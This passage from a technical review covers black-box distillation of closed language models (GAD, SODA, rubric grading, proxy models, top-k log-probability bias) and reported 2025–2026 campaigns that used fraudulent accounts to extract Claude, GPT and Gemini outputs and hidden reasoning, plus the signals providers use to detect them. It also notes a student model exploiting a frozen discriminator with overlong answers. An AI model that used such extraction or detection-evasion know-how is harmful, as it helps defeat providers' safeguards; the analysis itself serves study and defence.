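where P is the teacher's probability for the answer, Q is the student's, and c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The four-token example shows why, if each token now stands for a whole answer. The teacher gives A and D probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05, and the student gives them 0.40 and 0.10. A pair with A from the teacher and D from the student turns up with probability 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, and the reverse pair with probability 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. A is therefore the teacher's answer in three out of four such pairs. The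 loss is lowest when σ of the score difference is 0.75, which makes the difference log 3. The formula gives the same value, log(0.60/0.40) − log(0.05/0.10) = log 3.

Apart from the constant, this is the score that on-policy distillation computes from the teacher's probabilities, summed over the answer's tokens. Raising its average lowers the reverse KL divergence, so in principle text alone can provide the same training signal. In practice, the discriminator is trained on only one teacher answer per prompt and must generalise from those. It also gives a single score for the whole answer, which doesn't show which token went wrong.

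### The results with GPT-5

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models already tuned to follow instructions. For each test prompt, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer, then rated its own answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means the ratings were equal. In the table, "other" is the average over three other sets of prompts (Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna).

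| Model | Before, LMSYS | Fine-tuned, LMSYS | GAD, LMSYS | Before, other | Fine-tuned, other | GAD, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |
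| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | | | 49.8 | | |

GAD beat fine-tuning on the same teacher's text by 0.5 to 1.6 points on LMSYS and by 1.1 to 1.9 on the other prompts. If the reference answer gets an 8, the 7-billion-parameter student's gain on LMSYS equals about half a point out of ten. Human raters also preferred GAD, which won more than half the time and lost less than 30 per cent of the time in almost every comparison.

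Ye and colleagues describe the 14-billion-parameter student as comparable to GPT-5-Chat on LMSYS. The test distinguishes models too poorly to support a strong claim about ability, because the same Qwen model scored 50.0 on the Vicuna questions before distillation, while GPT-5-Chat scored 49.9.

Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o's ratings to choose which saved version of each student to report, which probably inflates the scores. Longer answers may account for some of GAD's lead. On LMSYS, the 7-billion-parameter GAD student wrote 414 tokens on average, compared with 320 for the fine-tuned student and 329 for the teacher, and the instructions to GPT-4o list level of detail among the qualities to reward.

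*Preference Leakage* (2025) identifies a further risk, that a judge gives inflated scores to students trained on text from a related model. That risk applies here because OpenAI made both the judge, GPT-4o, and the teacher, GPT-5. The bias could exaggerate the students' gain over the original models, but it is a weaker objection to GAD's lead over fine-tuning, since both students learned from GPT-5 text. The fine-tuned student copied more of the teacher's short word sequences than the GAD student did.

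### Older answers as bad examples

The discriminator has to keep training as the student changes. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student learned to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. But a discriminator trained only on the student's latest answers can forget earlier faults. If the student switches from inventing facts to refusing to answer, the discriminator is no longer trained on invented facts, and the student may return to them.

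Ma and colleagues at Meta therefore take half of the discriminator's examples from earlier versions of the student. With the same GPT-5 text and the same amount of discriminator training, this raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over using only the student's latest answers. They used three judge models, so the result depends less on any one of them.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, remove the discriminator altogether. They record one answer to each prompt from the original student, before any training, and fine-tune the student on the teacher's text. They then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The teacher's answer y⁺ is always the better one and the recorded answer y⁻ the worse:

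L = −log σ(β log[q(y⁺)/q_w(y⁺)] − β log[q(y⁻)/q_w(y⁻)])

Here q is the student being trained, q_w is a frozen copy of it from the end of fine-tuning, and β controls how far the student can move from that copy. Training a 7-billion-parameter student this way took about 4 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with about 40 hours for GAD.

SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. However, SODA's students always chose the most likely token, while GAD's sampled at a temperature of 0.8. This difference in decoding could explain the 0.9-point lead, so it isn't certain that SODA is better.

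A more informative test varied the source of the bad answers. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 49.2 with its own answers as the bad examples, 48.0 with a Llama model's and 47.7 with deliberately poor ones from GPT-4o-mini. Replacing its original answers with fresh ones partway through training lowered the score to 48.5 or less. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the newer answers were no longer reliably worse than the teacher's. The method should therefore suit small students best, because it assumes that the teacher's answer is better, and this becomes less reliable as the student improves.

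### The teacher as a grader

An API customer can also ask the teacher to grade the student's answers, then use the grades as rewards. This feedback is on-policy because the teacher judges what the student wrote, including mistakes that never appear in the teacher's own text. Developers have reported such grading requests in real distillation campaigns. But if all the answers to a prompt get the same grade, the student learns nothing from them.

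Hong and colleagues make the grades more detailed with rubrics. For each prompt, the teacher compares four of its own answers with eight from the student and writes 4 to 12 weighted criteria that the student tends to miss. It then marks each student answer against them without seeing the teacher's answers. The reward is

r = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is a criterion's weight and vₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

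One problem is to find when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the first three terms equal n(n + 1)(n + 2), which is always even, so the sum is odd. One student answer included the factors but not the complete argument, while another consisted of a made-up derivation and a guess of 337. The two answers scored 0.70 and 0.55 under a single overall grade, and 0.77 and 0.23 under the rubric.

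Hong and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, using GPT-5.2 as the teacher. These are average scores on four mathematics competitions, with the student's separate reasoning mode switched off.

| Feedback | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6% |
| GAD's discriminator | 19.5% |
| One overall grade from the teacher | 46.7% |
| Rubrics | 49.3% |

Grading of any kind produced most of the gain, and the rubrics added 2.6 points. When the rubrics were based on one teacher answer instead of four, the score on AIME 2024 fell from 65.0 to 47.1 per cent, below the 62.5 per cent from overall grades. Criteria based on a single solution can penalise other valid solutions.

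GAD's poor result also suggests that its success in conversations scored by a judge doesn't carry over to hard problems with checkable answers. Hong and colleagues think the discriminator could distinguish the weak student's answers from GPT-5.2's too easily, so its scores barely differed from one student answer to another.

### Copying decisions without copying style

A student trained on a teacher's text learns the teacher's wording along with its decisions. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) try to separate the two for web agents, models that carry out tasks in a browser. At each step, the student writes its reasoning, a plan and notes, then an action such as a click.

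The student first trains on successful runs by the teacher, GPT-5.5, then attempts the tasks itself. GPT-5.5 finds the first mistake in each of the student's failed runs and rewrites the steps from there on, using examples of the student's writing as a style guide.

Ishmam and Marino measure how foreign a correction is to the student by taking the student's average −log q over the corrected tokens and subtracting the same average over its own tokens. In ordinary corrections, the reasoning could have up to ten times the perplexity of the student's own, a difference of about 2.3 per token. The actions were much closer to what the student would have written and made up only a few per cent of the training loss, so most of the training went into imitating GPT-5.5's prose.

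WebKD also gives more weight to the parts of the reasoning that affect the action. If removing a sentence makes the corrected action much less likely under the student, that sentence gets a high weight. This calculation uses only the student's probabilities, so it works with a closed teacher. A penalty keeps the student's reasoning close to its earlier style while letting its actions change.

| Training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student | Tasks completed |
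|---|---|
| Teacher's successful runs | 29.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on task success | 30.4% |
| Corrections in the teacher's style | 33.0% |
| Corrections in the student's style | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, the teacher | 70.9% |

The last two students used the same training objective, so the 8.1-point difference between them is good evidence that style matters. Task completion is also a more reliable measure than a model's rating of an answer. However, the student completed only a little over half as many tasks as its teacher. On a separate test with live websites, every trained student scored below 8 per cent.

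### Estimating the hidden probabilities

Another approach is to train an open-weight model, called a proxy, to imitate the closed teacher, then use the proxy's probabilities as soft targets. In *Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters as proxies for GPT-4. They trained each proxy on GPT-4's answers and taught it to prefer them to its own. A 7-billion-parameter student then learned from both GPT-4's text and the proxy's probabilities, with more weight on examples where the proxy assigned GPT-4's answer a high probability.

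A proxy's only information about GPT-4 is the text it trained on. It can still help, because a large model may generalise from that text better than the student can, and its probabilities are less noisy than single sampled tokens. The proxy's errors pass to the student, and Chen, Chen and colleagues found that a poorly matched proxy made distillation much less effective. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a proxy against a discriminator, as GAD trains its student, but uses the proxy to estimate the closed model's uncertainty.

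*GrayKD* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does not need a large proxy. GPT-4o-mini writes two or three explanations of each answer, and an added module feeds them into the student. The student predicts the answer better with these explanations, and its probabilities become the soft targets for the same student without them. The student has 360 million parameters, and the added parts bring the total to 610 million.

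GrayKD averaged 27.6 on Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, compared with 23.6 for fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's text and 23.9 for a proxy. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the soft targets resemble GPT-4o-mini's real probabilities, and these scores don't show that they do. GrayKD trains on reference answers as well as GPT's text, which could raise its overlap with the references in the test.

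### Comparisons with the teacher's real probabilities

| Method | Teacher | Baseline trained on a teacher's probabilities | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | GPT-5-Chat | None | GPT-4o's ratings, human preferences |
| GAD with older answers | GPT-5-Chat | None | Three judge models |
| SODA | GPT-5-Chat | None | GPT-4o's ratings |
| WebKD | GPT-5.5 | None | Completed tasks |
| Proxy-KD | GPT-4 | From a different teacher, Llama 2 70B | Standard benchmarks |
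| GrayKD | GPT-4o-mini | From a different teacher, SmolLM2 1.7B | Word overlap |
| Rubrics | Qwen3, 30 billion | From the same teacher | Correct answers in mathematics |

The two studies with different teachers can't isolate the value of access, because when a student of GPT-4 beats a student of Llama 2, the better teacher may be the reason. Ye and colleagues also tested GAD with an open-weight Qwen teacher, but their students were Llama models with incompatible tokenizers, so they didn't include a student trained on Qwen's probabilities.

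In the rubric study, the student trained only on text scored 45.9 per cent, while the one trained on the same teacher's probabilities scored 32.8. A variant that exaggerates the probability signal reached 35.3, so on these figures access to the teacher's probabilities gave no advantage over text alone. The Qwen team's comparison with reinforcement learning suggests the opposite.

The probability baseline was probably weaker than it could have been. Its student's accuracy on AIME 2024 was still rising when training ended, from 42.1 to 45.4 per cent between the last two checkpoints. Hong and colleagues also used the same learning rate for all the on-policy methods and skipped the initial training on teacher text that the Qwen team used. Their finding that the teacher's probabilities ranked correct answers below wrong ones applies only to answers from the rubric-trained students. For the original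 student's answers, the teacher's probabilities ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 66 per cent of the time.

The student also already had much of the necessary ability. With its reasoning mode on, the original Qwen3 model averages 53.0 per cent on the same four competitions, more than the rubric-trained student scored with it off. Training the student in reasoning mode with GPT-5.2's rubrics raised its AIME 2024 score only from 70.4 to 75.4 per cent. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 student, which started much weaker, improved from 6.9 to 8.4 per cent on average. Rubrics may therefore be better at drawing out existing skill than at adding new skill. Comparison with a student trained by reinforcement learning against an answer key would help to separate these effects, but the study doesn't include one.

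Someone with the weights could use the teacher as a grader and also have it score every token. The advantage of having the weights is therefore how much the token scores add for a student that already learns from rubrics. None of these studies trained a student on both rubrics and token scores.

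## APIs that return the top few token probabilities

The methods for closed teachers in the previous section used only text, but some APIs also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. These can serve as partial soft targets for a student. But training a student as if they were the teacher's whole distribution can make it worse at predicting text than one trained without a teacher. The major providers no longer offer these log-probabilities for their newest and strongest models.

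### What a response contains

According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the response can include the log-probability of each token the model generates, along with a list of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at that position and their log-probabilities. In the example with tokens A to D, a customer who asked for the top three would receive −0.51 for A, −1.39 for B and −2.30 for C. Raising e to each of these powers gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10. All other tokens share the remaining 0.05, but the customer can't tell how it is divided among them.

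An API that returns the probabilities of the top 20 tokens gives far more information than text alone, but far less than the full logits, which cover a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more. Each token outside the top 20 has a probability of at most 1/21, just under 5 per cent, but together these tokens can account for a large share of the total probability.

If the model generates a token from outside the top 20, the API returns a placeholder of −9999 instead of the real log-probability. The API also returns log-probabilities only for the model's own message, so a customer can't use it to copy Alibaba's method for Qwen3, which had the teacher score the student's text.

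### Which models return them

The table shows the position in late November 2026.

| Provider | Without log-probabilities | With log-probabilities | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 3 models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 |
| Anthropic | All Claude models, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | None | None |

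According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model, always use reasoning, so they never return log-probabilities. The older models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without separate reasoning, will shut down on 14 January 2027.

Customers may get fewer than the documented 20 alternatives per token. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, posters tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Every model returned the log-probability of the token it generated. When a poster requested two or more alternatives, GPT-5.1 returned up to five, but the others returned server errors. Another poster later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from GPT-5.4 mini.

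Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. pub.dev's *logprobs property*, a reference page for a Gemini software library, gives a maximum of 20. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer posting as J_Kvt found that the two newer models returned none, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that Google intended this for all Gemini 3 models, but gave no reason. Withdrawing log-probabilities also affects customers who have no interest in distillation, such as those checking how confident a model is in a classification, a use Google suggested in its announcement.

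Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's API use Claude. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty.

Under OpenAI's restriction, customers can get either the model's best answers, which rely on reasoning, or token probabilities for weaker answers. Someone with the weights can get the best answers along with the probabilities for every token, including those in the reasoning.

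### Why renormalising the top tokens misleads a student

Suppose a teacher assigns tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, and splits the remaining 0.10 evenly among 100 other tokens. An API returns only the top three probabilities, which sum to 0.90, so a trainer might divide each by 0.90 to make them sum to 1.

| Token | Teacher | Top three, renormalised |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.667 |
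| B | 0.200 | 0.222 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| Each of the 100 others | 0.001 | 0 |

A student that learns this target is overconfident in the top three tokens and never outputs any of the others, which together make up one in ten of the teacher's outputs.

Leaving the three probabilities as they are doesn't solve the problem, as Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, show. Let a be the sum of the top k probabilities. The gradient on the student's logit for token i is then

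a·qᵢ − pᵢ for a token in the top k, and a·qᵢ for any other

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The first expression is zero only when qᵢ = pᵢ/a, which is the renormalised value. The second is zero only when the student gives the token no probability at all. A student that already matched the teacher exactly would get a gradient of 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.60 = −0.06 on A and +0.0009 on each minor token, so training would move it away from the teacher.

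More data doesn't remove this error either, because the error pushes the student in the same direction every time. The noise in sampled text averages out because it pushes the student in different directions.

### Sampling tokens in proportion to their probability

Anshumann and colleagues, who work at Samsung, instead draw tokens at random from the teacher's full distribution at each position. If token i comes up nᵢ times in N draws, its target is nᵢ/N. Each draw picks token i with probability pᵢ, so the expected target is

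E[nᵢ/N] = N·pᵢ/N = pᵢ

The target is therefore unbiased for every token, including rare ones. The gradient is also unbiased because it depends linearly on the target.

With 50 draws in the example above, A comes up about 30 times. Each minor token comes up at only about 5 per cent of such positions, where its target is usually 0.02, or 20 times its real probability. Its target is zero at the other positions, so its average target equals its real probability of 0.001.

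At a single position, this target is usually less accurate than the renormalised top three. Its expected squared error, summed over all tokens, is 0.012, compared with 0.005 for the top three. Anshumann and colleagues prove that, of all sets of k tokens, the renormalised top k has the smallest total absolute error. Sampling does better over many positions because its errors cancel. For a student of 300 million parameters, the researchers measured the angle between each method's gradient and the gradient from the full distribution. The angle was 4 degrees when sampling about 12 distinct tokens per position, 58 degrees with the top 12, and 30 degrees with the top 300.

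An unbiased target can still be too noisy to train on. In one experiment, training diverged when tokens were drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, even though the weights were corrected to keep the target unbiased.

Someone with the weights can choose any of these targets. Google DeepMind sampled 256 vocabulary entries per position for Gemma 3. An API that ranks tokens by probability returns only the k most likely tokens.

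### Results for students of 300 million to 3 billion parameters

Anshumann and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter teacher to train 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text. Calibration error in the table is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Target at each position | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual next token, no teacher | 2.81 | 1.2% |
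| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 25 | 2.82 | 3.2% |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Training on the top 12 token probabilities harmed the student about as much as training on the full distribution helped it. With the top 20, OpenAI's limit, the loss was 2.83, still worse than with no teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found a larger penalty even with 128 logits, so the number of top tokens a student needs varies between set-ups.

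Assigning the leftover probability to the token that actually came next in the text recovers most of the benefit. When Anshumann and colleagues did this, the top-20 student's loss fell to 2.76, which by their measure closed 73 per cent of the gap between no teacher and the full distribution. The target is still biased, but rare tokens now get some probability when they occur. Another method treats all tokens outside the top k as one extra token, so the student learns their total probability. With the top 50, this gave a loss of 2.77. Spreading the leftover evenly over the vocabulary gave a higher loss, 2.85, because real token probabilities are far from uniform.

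The gain in loss disappeared with longer training. After 100 billion tokens, the students trained with no teacher, with sampled tokens and with the full distribution all had a loss of 2.48. This fits Busbridge and colleagues' finding that ordinary training eventually catches up. The two students with a teacher still averaged 1.2 points higher than the one without on tests of common sense, science and word prediction.

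A larger experiment used Llama 3 8B to teach 3-billion-parameter students on 100 billion tokens. The table shows each student's average score on the same tests before and after instruction tuning. The last column shows Llama 3.1 405B's ratings of the tuned students' written answers compared with reference answers.

| Target | Loss | Tests, before tuning | Tests, after tuning | Rated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
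| No teacher | 2.37 | 55.6 | 54.5 | 60.2 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 56.6 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.35 | 57.5 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 62.2 |

The top-k students predicted web text worse than the student with no teacher but did better on the tests, possibly because most of these tests ask a model to choose between given answers. That choice depends on how the model ranks the answers, and inflating the top probabilities changes the ranking less than it changes the probabilities themselves. The top-k students did less well in ratings of written answers, where the top-12 student came last. Differences of a few points in these ratings may be noise, since the student trained on sampled tokens beat the one trained on the full distribution by 3.4 points, even though sampled tokens only approximate that distribution.

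Web text is also a hard case for truncation. When Anshumann and colleagues kept just enough tokens to cover 98 per cent of the probability, with a limit of 100, they needed 50 on average. An API customer would train on the teacher's answers instead. In answers containing code or mathematics, the top 20 tokens probably cover nearly all the probability at most positions, so the bias should be smaller.

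### Storing the targets

A trainer who wants to reuse a teacher's probabilities has to store them. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the full 16-bit logits take 256 kilobytes for every token of training text.

Sparse targets are thousands of times smaller. Anshumann and colleagues sampled each target with 50 draws, so each stored token needs a 17-bit vocabulary index and a count out of 50, which fits in 7 bits. That makes 3 bytes per stored token, or 36 bytes for twelve. For top-k targets, the table assumes six bytes per stored token, as Guigon and colleagues used. It gives totals for a trillion tokens of web text and for 4.3 billion tokens of reasoning text, the size of DeepSeek's set.

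| Target | Bytes per position | A trillion tokens | 4.3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logits, 16-bit | 256,000 | 256 petabytes | 1.1 petabytes |
| Top 50 | 300 | 300 terabytes | 1.3 terabytes |
| Top 20 | 120 | 120 terabytes | 516 gigabytes |
| 12 sampled tokens | 36 | 36 terabytes | 155 gigabytes |

Storage is therefore a small obstacle for someone with stolen weights. The thief could run the teacher over the text once, keep the sampled targets on an ordinary drive and train many students from them. Reading stored targets also made training 1.7 to 2.6 times faster than running the teacher alongside the student. These figures exclude the teacher's initial run, so a thief who trained only one student would save less time.

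The stored probabilities for each token are valid only if the student sees the same preceding text as the teacher did. Anshumann and colleagues packed several documents into each training sequence and at first shuffled them differently for the teacher and the student. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, the student got 90 per cent of the benefit of a live teacher. When they used the same order for both, it got 96 per cent.

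### What two papers revealed in 2024

In 2024 two groups showed that the probabilities an API returned could reveal facts about the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, confirming that their hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers respectively. They also determined the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden states, which Matthew Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated at about 4,096 numbers in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. OpenAI and Google responded to the Carlini group's work by changing their APIs to make such extraction harder.

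A model's width is commercially sensitive, but knowing it helps little in training a student model. The final layer can't compute the teacher's answers without the layers below it, which neither group recovered.

### How much of the advantage the top 20 supplies

A top-20 interface, where available, can supply most of the benefit of soft targets on the teacher's own text. The text helps correct the truncation because each token the teacher writes is a sample from its full distribution. In the example with 100 minor tokens, a trainer could use the exact probabilities for A, B and C, and add an ordinary next-token loss whenever the teacher wrote one of the minor tokens. The gradient is then correct on average for all 103 tokens, provided the text was sampled at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded. For a student close to the teacher, the gradient's variance is 0.14, compared with 0.59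 for text alone and 0.012 for someone with the weights who draws 50 samples. Anshumann and colleagues didn't test this combination.

This is a limited gain for a customer who can buy plenty of text, but it matters more when text is scarce or expensive.

An API that returns only the top 20 token probabilities, and only for the model's own answers, doesn't provide the other advantages of having the weights. It can't be used to score a student's text, prune the teacher or learn anything about the teacher's hidden reasoning.

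Someone with the weights can also adapt the teacher to unfamiliar training text, as Nvidia did before distilling its pruned models. Anshumann and colleagues tested this with a 300-million-parameter student and Llama 3 8B as the teacher. The student's loss was 2.99 with no teacher, 2.98 with the unadapted teacher, and 2.96 with a teacher that had first trained on 50 billion tokens of the new text.

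## The 2025–2026 distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT and Gemini

Anthropic's API returns no token probabilities for any Claude model, so a company that distils Claude without permission has to train on text. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and three US government agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a large scale, and Google reported a campaign against Gemini. The student models were mostly the Chinese companies' main model families, so these cases are poor evidence of how good a compact student can get. They are more useful for estimating how much text an API customer can collect before the provider stops it.

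### The volumes Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges (a request and its response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out tasks with many steps). DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics to provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

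In September Anthropic accused seven companies and gave much larger figures for five of them. The last column is the total divided by the number of days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
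| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate it would have taken less than seven hours to match the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train its small reasoning models in 2025.

However, the exchange counts measure how much access each company had to Claude better than they measure how much it trained on. A coding agent may send dozens of requests to finish one task. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of the 3 million exchanges from one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. The companies also shared some routes to Claude. Anthropic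 found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts it had linked to Alibaba.

### Accusations from the US government, OpenAI and Google

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They also call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

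Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with that claim. The agencies list 12 models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. These two models could only have contributed to later versions of V3 and R1, which the agencies don't distinguish from the originals. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so using it required no access to OpenAI's API.

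The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot was already answering accusations about K3 in July, so Moonshot would have used any Fable data late in K3's training, when models acquire much of their skill at reasoning and coding.

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes its accusation that DeepSeek had taken hidden reasoning traces from OpenAI's API around the time of R1's release. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in early July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from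 more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

These numbers are far smaller than Anthropic's, partly because OpenAI counted only requests that matched a particular extraction pattern over two days. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether one actor was behind all of it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI gave no success rate. In November, according to OKDIARIO, OpenAI also attributed some attempts to DeepSeek.

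Google's account is the least detailed. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google said a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, and blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge.

### How good the evidence is

The accusers have published totals and descriptions of the campaigns, but not the underlying records. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, which covers a later accusation, notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would prove the campaigns took place.

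Anthropic's evidence of who sent the requests seems stronger than its evidence of what they achieved. In February Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's public product plans. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. If Anthropic describes the records accurately, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

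The agreement between accusers adds some support to the allegations, but the accusers may not have reached their conclusions independently. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers and the authorities, and OpenAI passed its findings to the Frontier Model Forum and the government. Government agencies may therefore be repeating some of the companies' evidence rather than confirming it.

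The accused companies have said little. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied in July creating Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Z.ai didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October.

How much Claude or GPT outputs improved these companies' models is much less certain. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the disputed text, and only the accused companies could do that. DeepSeek credits R1's reasoning ability mainly to reinforcement learning, and acknowledges only that the web pages used to train V3 happened to include text generated by other models. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of the number of samples DeepSeek generated to train its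 own small student models, and some of those exchanges were grading tasks. But a small number of exchanges could still have a large effect, as the thousand Gemini samples used to train s1 showed.

Anthropic has some information about how the student models were developed. It says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used Claude to help build infrastructure for developing models. Anthropic also says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's text, and it may have identified those models from this activity. It doesn't give the models' scores before and after that training.

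In its strongest example of harm, Anthropic says Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from American models while developing GLM-5.3. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. That assessment measures what GLM-5.3 can do, but not how much distillation contributed. Zhipu might have reached much of that level without distillation.

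The accusers also gain from the claim that their rivals depend on them. In February Anthropic, which supports US limits on chip exports to China, argued that the Chinese companies' rapid progress does not show that the limits are failing, because much of it depends on American models. It added that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. That is true of training the student, but when a company distils through the API, the teacher runs on the provider's hardware. The Decoder found it ironic that Google and OpenAI, which trained their models on other people's writing, were complaining about data theft.

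"Theft" may be the wrong legal term for API distillation. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, thinks the campaigns as the developers describe them are very unlikely to support a successful trade-secret claim in the United States. Distillation often breaches a provider's terms of service, but calling every such breach theft would put no limit on what the term covers. LawAI considers false identities and misrepresented credentials more serious because they could support a civil or criminal claim under computer-fraud law. Someone who copied a developer's guarded weights would probably be in a much worse legal position.

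### How providers recognise a campaign

A single request for training text can look like ordinary work. One of Anthropic's examples resembles a prompt that any business might write, asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic and the US agencies have published several signals of this kind:

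- a large volume of requests concentrated on a few skills
- prompts that repeat the same structure
- tasks that match what is most valuable for training a model
- accounts that share payment methods or send requests in step with one another
- new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their type

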